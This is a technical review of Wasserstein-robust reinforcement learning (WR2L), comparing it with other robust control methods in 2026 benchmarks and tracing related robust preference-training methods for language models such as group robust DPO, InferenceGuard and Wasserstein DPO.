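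In 2022 Neufeld and Sester introduced a Wasserstein-robust form of Q-learning and proved that it converges. WR2L lacks a guarantee of this kind. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) derives formulas for improving a policy directly over a fixed number of steps. These formulas hold without extra stability assumptions when states and actions are finite, and under explicit stability conditions in bounded continuous spaces. Both approaches use a separate Wasserstein ball for each state and action, so they solve a different problem from WR2L's.

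### Comparisons from 2026

WR2L's main lasting contribution is its formulation. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a concrete example of control with Wasserstein balls, but two experimental comparisons from the same year did not test it.

The larger of the two comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of 17 robust algorithms. Their main experiment tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 changes to the environment, with five training seeds each. They scored every task on a common scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns. From the mildest of four levels of change to the most severe, both groups' scores fell, and the robust methods' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

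When the physics changed, the best method that learned by interacting with a simulator was domain randomisation with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience for many updates. For Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10%. This makes the missing comparison in the 2019 paper more serious. However, some of domain randomisation's lead probably comes from soft actor-critic, because Chen and colleagues ran robust adversarial reinforcement learning on top of PPO and a related algorithm, and methods that reuse old experience generally did better on the locomotion tasks anyway. Measured against their own base algorithms, domain randomisation and adversarial forces together gained an average of 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 9.6.

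*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it matches the methods' network sizes and amounts of training data. It also tests EPOpt. Its own method, RAPO, samples simulators with different physics and weights each in proportion to exp(−βh), where h is the policy's estimated value in that simulator. With β = 1, a simulator with h = 8 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with h = 10. Within each run, a second network gives bad next states more weight.

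The Walker experiment scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. PPO's performance collapsed once a parameter left the training range of 0.8 to 1.2. Domain randomisation only slowed the decline, adversarial forces gave unstable results, and EPOpt was overly cautious. In a second task, a quadrotor had to carry a load on a cable along a set path. The harder condition used a heavier load and a longer cable than any in training, and doubled the range of random disturbances.

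| Method | Tracking error in training range (cm) | Tracking error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Robust adversarial RL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

EPOpt followed the path slightly better than domain randomisation outside the training range, but it crashed more often and was less accurate inside the range. Concentrating on the worst samples therefore brought no clear benefit here. This doesn't settle the argument for gradient search, because that argument is strongest when many parameters vary at once.

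RAPO's lead is large, though its inventors ran the test. The tracking errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crash most look better than they are. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but the reported rates of 12% and 16% would then be impossible, because each crash would count for 5%. If RAPO did fly 20 times without crashing, that record would still be consistent with a true crash rate as high as 14%. Kim and Sreenath cite WR2L as a preprint, which suggests that no conference had published it by then.

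Robustness to changed physics does not guarantee robustness to other problems. When Chen and colleagues tested their strongest methods on Hopper with several disturbances, delays alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Combining the disturbances lowered it more than any single one did.

A policy can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. In a drawer-opening task with a simulated robot arm, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% performance of a method designed for safety. But none of its runs stayed within the permitted limit on joint strain, while 84% of the safer method's runs did. The 2019 tests of WR2L measured only returns, so they could not detect such a problem.

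### What WR2L requires in practice

The first requirement is a simulator whose adjustable parameters cover the errors that matter on the real machine.

The second is a radius with some basis in measurement. In the earlier two-parameter example, ε = 0.02 is just large enough to cover an uncertainty of 0.1 in the first parameter, but it also lets the second move by 0.2. If measurements have already fixed the second to within 0.05, the adversary can still choose values that the engineer has ruled out. Separate ranges for each parameter, as in domain randomisation, would describe this knowledge better.

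A single radius makes more sense when the engineer knows the total prediction error but not its causes. The engineer can estimate this error from recordings of the real machine by starting the simulator from each recorded state, applying the recorded action, and averaging the squared difference between the predicted and observed next states. Sensor noise inflates this estimate, and some of the error may come from effects that no parameter setting can reproduce. The recordings should cover the movements that the finished policy will make.

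*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, then training for the remaining uncertainty, because too much variation can make a policy slow or imprecise even on the normal robot. It also advises testing the policy both on the normal robot and on settings kept out of training. The advice is about domain randomisation, but a large radius in WR2L carries the same risk of a slow or imprecise policy.

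The third requirement is enough simulation to estimate the adversary's gradients. If each estimate uses 20 perturbations with both signs, each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the adversary makes ten updates, one search takes 400,000 simulator steps. PPO in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues collects 2,048 steps per policy update, so searching before every update would take about 200 times as many steps as collecting the policy's own training data. Searching once per 100 updates cuts this to about twice as many, but the policy then trains for longer against physics that may no longer be its worst case.

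Domain randomisation needs no search, so it is the sensible method to try first. WR2L becomes worthwhile when many parameters are uncertain and a policy trained by randomisation still fails on combinations of them that random draws rarely produce. An engineer can look for such failures by freezing that policy and running only WR2L's adversary against it, from several starting points.

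## From uncertain dynamics to uncertain preferences in language models

WR2L protects a policy against errors in the simulator's physics, but the reward function can be wrong too. At the end of *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah and colleagues planned to extend robustness to reward functions and state representations. In 2024 Bou Ammar co-wrote a method that trains a language model for whichever group of people it serves worst, again as a game against an adversary. The mathematics only partly supports reading the 2019 paper as an early step towards his alignment research, and the citations do not support that reading.

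### How language models learn from preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it on human preferences, developers show labellers a prompt x with two responses and ask which is better. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each response a hidden reward r and assumes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the language model, often with PPO, to earn a high reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, π_ref.

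Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. For any reward function, the best policy under this penalty is π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and Z(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Developers can then train the policy directly on each preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l:

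loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms inside the bracket are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to about 0.22.

### Training for the worst-served group

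An average loss can hide a group that the model serves badly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assign each comparison to a known group, such as a country, and add the group's name to the prompt. Their method, group robust preference optimization, then solves

min over π, max over α, of Σ α_g · loss_g(π)

where the weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. (Ramesh and colleagues shorten the name to GRPO, which more often means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method.) The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the policy is minimising the worst group's loss.

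The algorithm moves the weights gradually by multiplying each α_g by exp(η · loss_g), where η is a step size, and rescaling the weights to sum to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.3. With η = 1, the multipliers are about 2.46 and 1.35, and the new weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. If the losses stayed the same for five rounds, the first group's weight would reach 0.95.

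This example is simplified, because the algorithm samples one comparison at a time. It samples groups in proportion to their size and divides each loss by the group's share of the data, so a small group is sampled less often but gets larger updates. The algorithm then updates the policy with a gradient step on the same comparison, scaled by the group's new weight.

Unlike WR2L, this method has a convergence theorem. It applies when the loss is convex in the policy's parameters, as it can be when developers train only the model's last layer. If the parameters are averaged over all training steps, their worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable value, and the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps.

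Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The datasets ranged from 309 examples for China to 712 for Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was a random other option. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that has a squared loss and is less prone to overfitting.

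Over five training runs, the robust version achieved a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It put more weight on the second and fifth groups, which the model had performed worst on before preference training. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. They had two of the three largest datasets, so a lack of data would not explain the model's difficulty with them.

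The test measures fairness between countries but not within them. If 51% of a country's respondents choose one answer and 49% choose another, the training data record only the first as preferred.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran simulations with two groups. When the groups differed only in size, weighting the data to compensate for size worked almost as well as the adaptive weights. The adaptive weights helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some of these simulations, however, the robust version of IPO overfitted and made worse choices for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

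Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. They suggest minimising a blend of the average and worst-group losses, but leave open how to weight the two.

### Similar games, different sources

The preference method and WR2L both train against a worst case and alternate between updating the policy and the adversary. WR2L's adversary varies continuous physical parameters within a radius of a reference simulator, while the preference adversary can only mix the groups on a fixed list. With five groups, finding the worst case means comparing five numbers. The preference method's uncertainty set has no radius, reference distribution or Wasserstein distance.

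The policies also receive different information. A WR2L policy doesn't receive the robot's mass or friction as input, so it needs one way of walking that works on both light and heavy robots. The language model's input specifies which group it is answering for.

Suppose 80% of people want answer A, 20% want answer B, and each person is satisfied only by the answer they want. If a model has no information about who is asking, always answering A satisfies the most people on average but nobody in the minority. Choosing each answer half the time gives both groups a 50% chance of satisfaction, which is the best possible worst case. If the model's input identifies the person's group, the model can satisfy everyone, and the average and worst-case objectives no longer conflict.

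Ramesh and colleagues show this in general in Lemma 4 of their paper. If the policy can take any form, the ordinary optimum for a given reward function, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, also solves the worst-group problem. Each group's prompts are separate inputs, so the policy can give every group its best responses without making another group's responses worse. The same would be true of an unrestricted robot controller that received the exact mass and friction as inputs.

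The lemma also implies that the method's robustness must come from how it fits the rewards. Putting the unchanged optimum into the ordinary reward-fitting loss gives ordinary DPO. According to Proposition 2 in the same paper, this substitution gives the worst-group loss, but the proof also puts the maximum over groups into the reward-fitting loss. The group weights matter because, in practice, a network has limited data and shares its parameters across groups, so improving answers for one country can worsen them for another.

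There is little evidence in the papers that the 2024 work grew out of WR2L. The May 2024 preprint by Ramesh and colleagues does not cite the 2019 paper. It instead credits group distributionally robust optimisation, which Oren and colleagues applied to language modelling and Sagawa and colleagues to image classification in the months after WR2L appeared. Both the 2019 and 2024 papers cite Namkoong and Duchi's 2016 work on gradient methods for distributionally robust optimisation, but that work uses f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, rather than the Wasserstein distance.

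The two papers share only one author, Bou Ammar, who is sixth of seven on the later one. He may have brought ideas from the earlier project without citing it. But min-max training was already common by 2019, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The remark about reward functions is also only a plan, with no method and no mention of groups of people who disagree.

### A safety budget during generation

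Bou Ammar's later work on safety also has a different source. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which steers a language model's responses without changing its weights. Bou Ammar and Jun Wang, another author of the 2019 paper, co-wrote it.

InferenceGuard treats writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the transition is known and deterministic. An adversary like WR2L's therefore has no uncertain dynamics to exploit, and the danger lies in which tokens the model chooses.

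The method adds the remaining safety budget z to the state. The budget starts at a chosen value, and each token with safety cost c changes it to

new z = (z − c) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, costs of 3, 4 and 5 leave 7, then 3, then −2. Once the budget is used up, the task cost becomes infinite. A policy with any chance of overspending then has an infinite expected cost, so if an optimal policy has a finite cost, it stays within the budget with probability one. This is the "almost sure" guarantee. It depends on such a policy existing, and the argument requires safety costs that are never negative.

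The working version replaces infinity with a large number. With a penalty of 100, a 1% chance of overspending adds only 1 to the expected cost, and a better answer might outweigh that. The program samples several short continuations, keeps the most promising and repeats. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether each continuation will stay within the budget and how good the finished answer will be. These predictions can be wrong, and all the sampled continuations may be unsafe.

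On a standard set of safety prompts, 91.04% of responses stayed within the total cost budget of 10 with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% did with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. A learned cost model measured these costs. The guarantee also covers only what the cost function penalises, so a harmful answer that the cost model rates as harmless counts as safe.

Ji and colleagues credit the budget-tracking idea to a 2022 method by Aivar Sootla and colleagues for reinforcement learning outside language models. Ji's team extended that method's guarantees to a language model's internal representations and back to the text. They do not cite the 2019 paper. Abdullah and colleagues had thanked Sootla for discussions of optimisation and control theory, so the researchers knew one another, but InferenceGuard adopted the safety budget, not WR2L's game over the physics.

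### Wasserstein methods for preferences

The closest counterpart to WR2L in preference training is *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by Xu, Vemuri and colleagues at Texas A&M University, Tencent and Google DeepMind. Their method, Wasserstein DPO, places a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels in the training data. It then trains the policy to minimise the worst expected DPO loss over that ball, and needs no group labels.

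Searching the ball directly is impractical, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

ρ · √( average of |slope of the loss with respect to each example|² )

Suppose the radius ρ is 0.1 and two examples have slopes of 1 and 7. If the adversary moves both by 0.1, the average loss rises by about 0.4. If it instead moves the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.14, the mean squared distance is the same, but the average loss rises by 0.5, which equals the penalty.

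The mathematics is the same as in WR2L's adversarial step, where the predicted drop in return is √(2ε · gᵀH₀⁻¹g). Applying that formula to movements of the training examples, with a limit on the mean squared distance they move, gives the penalty in Wasserstein DPO. However, Xu and colleagues derive the penalty from general results on Wasserstein optimisation and do not cite the 2019 paper. Text is discrete, so the slopes depend on how the method represents words as numbers, much as WR2L's distances depend on the units of the robot's state.

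Xu and colleagues also developed a Kullback-Leibler version, which gives each example a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). With τ = 1, losses of 0.9 and 0.3 give weights of 0.65 and 0.35, the same as in the group example. Although the group method accumulates these weights over time, its adversary is closer to this version than to the Wasserstein version.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, on preferences that mainly rewarded expressions of fear, then shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another, they trained models with one billion parameters on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five test quality scores, three of which were not used in training.

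They also tested larger models on general abilities. The scores for a model with three billion parameters were:

| Test | DPO | Wasserstein DPO | Kullback-Leibler DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Mixed hard tasks (BBH) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Expert-level questions (GPQA) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
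| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Wasserstein DPO clearly improved only instruction following, and the Kullback-Leibler version improved it more. Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version on their eight-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation. These tests measure general skills, so they are weaker evidence about changing preferences than the first two experiments.

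In the available theory, robustness also slows learning. For a simple class of policies, the bound on the error in Wasserstein DPO's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, while the bound for ordinary DPO shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data rather than four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would remove this difference.

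Other researchers have varied the approach. Xu and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues used distributional robustness to handle noisy preference labels, and that Mandal and colleagues defined their uncertainty sets with total variation, another measure of distance between distributions. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies robust alignment to online training and cites Xu and colleagues throughout. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to regularise the policy itself. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* treats preference training as a related problem involving similar ideas.

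*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) is the closest match to the plan to make policies robust to errors in the reward function. In RLHF, the learned reward often keeps rising as training continues, while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. To address this, Wang, Liu and Blanchet place a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward and let an adversary choose the true reward from it. The adversary can choose separately for each prompt, much as it does for each state in a rectangular decision process.

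Wang and colleagues minimise the policy's worst-case regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for the same true reward. WR2L instead maximises the worst-case return. Suppose the learned rewards for two answers are 1.0 and 0.8, and the adversary can change them by a total of 1. A policy that maximises the worst-case reward ignores the learned ranking and picks each answer half the time, because the adversary would lower the reward of whichever answer the policy favoured. Minimising the worst-case regret leads the policy to pick the higher-rated answer 60% of the time.

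In their experiment, a separate "gold" reward model judged quality. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for Group Relative Policy Optimization and 1.20 for PPO. Maximising the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, worse than using no robust method. Applying WR2L's objective unchanged to uncertain rewards could therefore make a language model worse.
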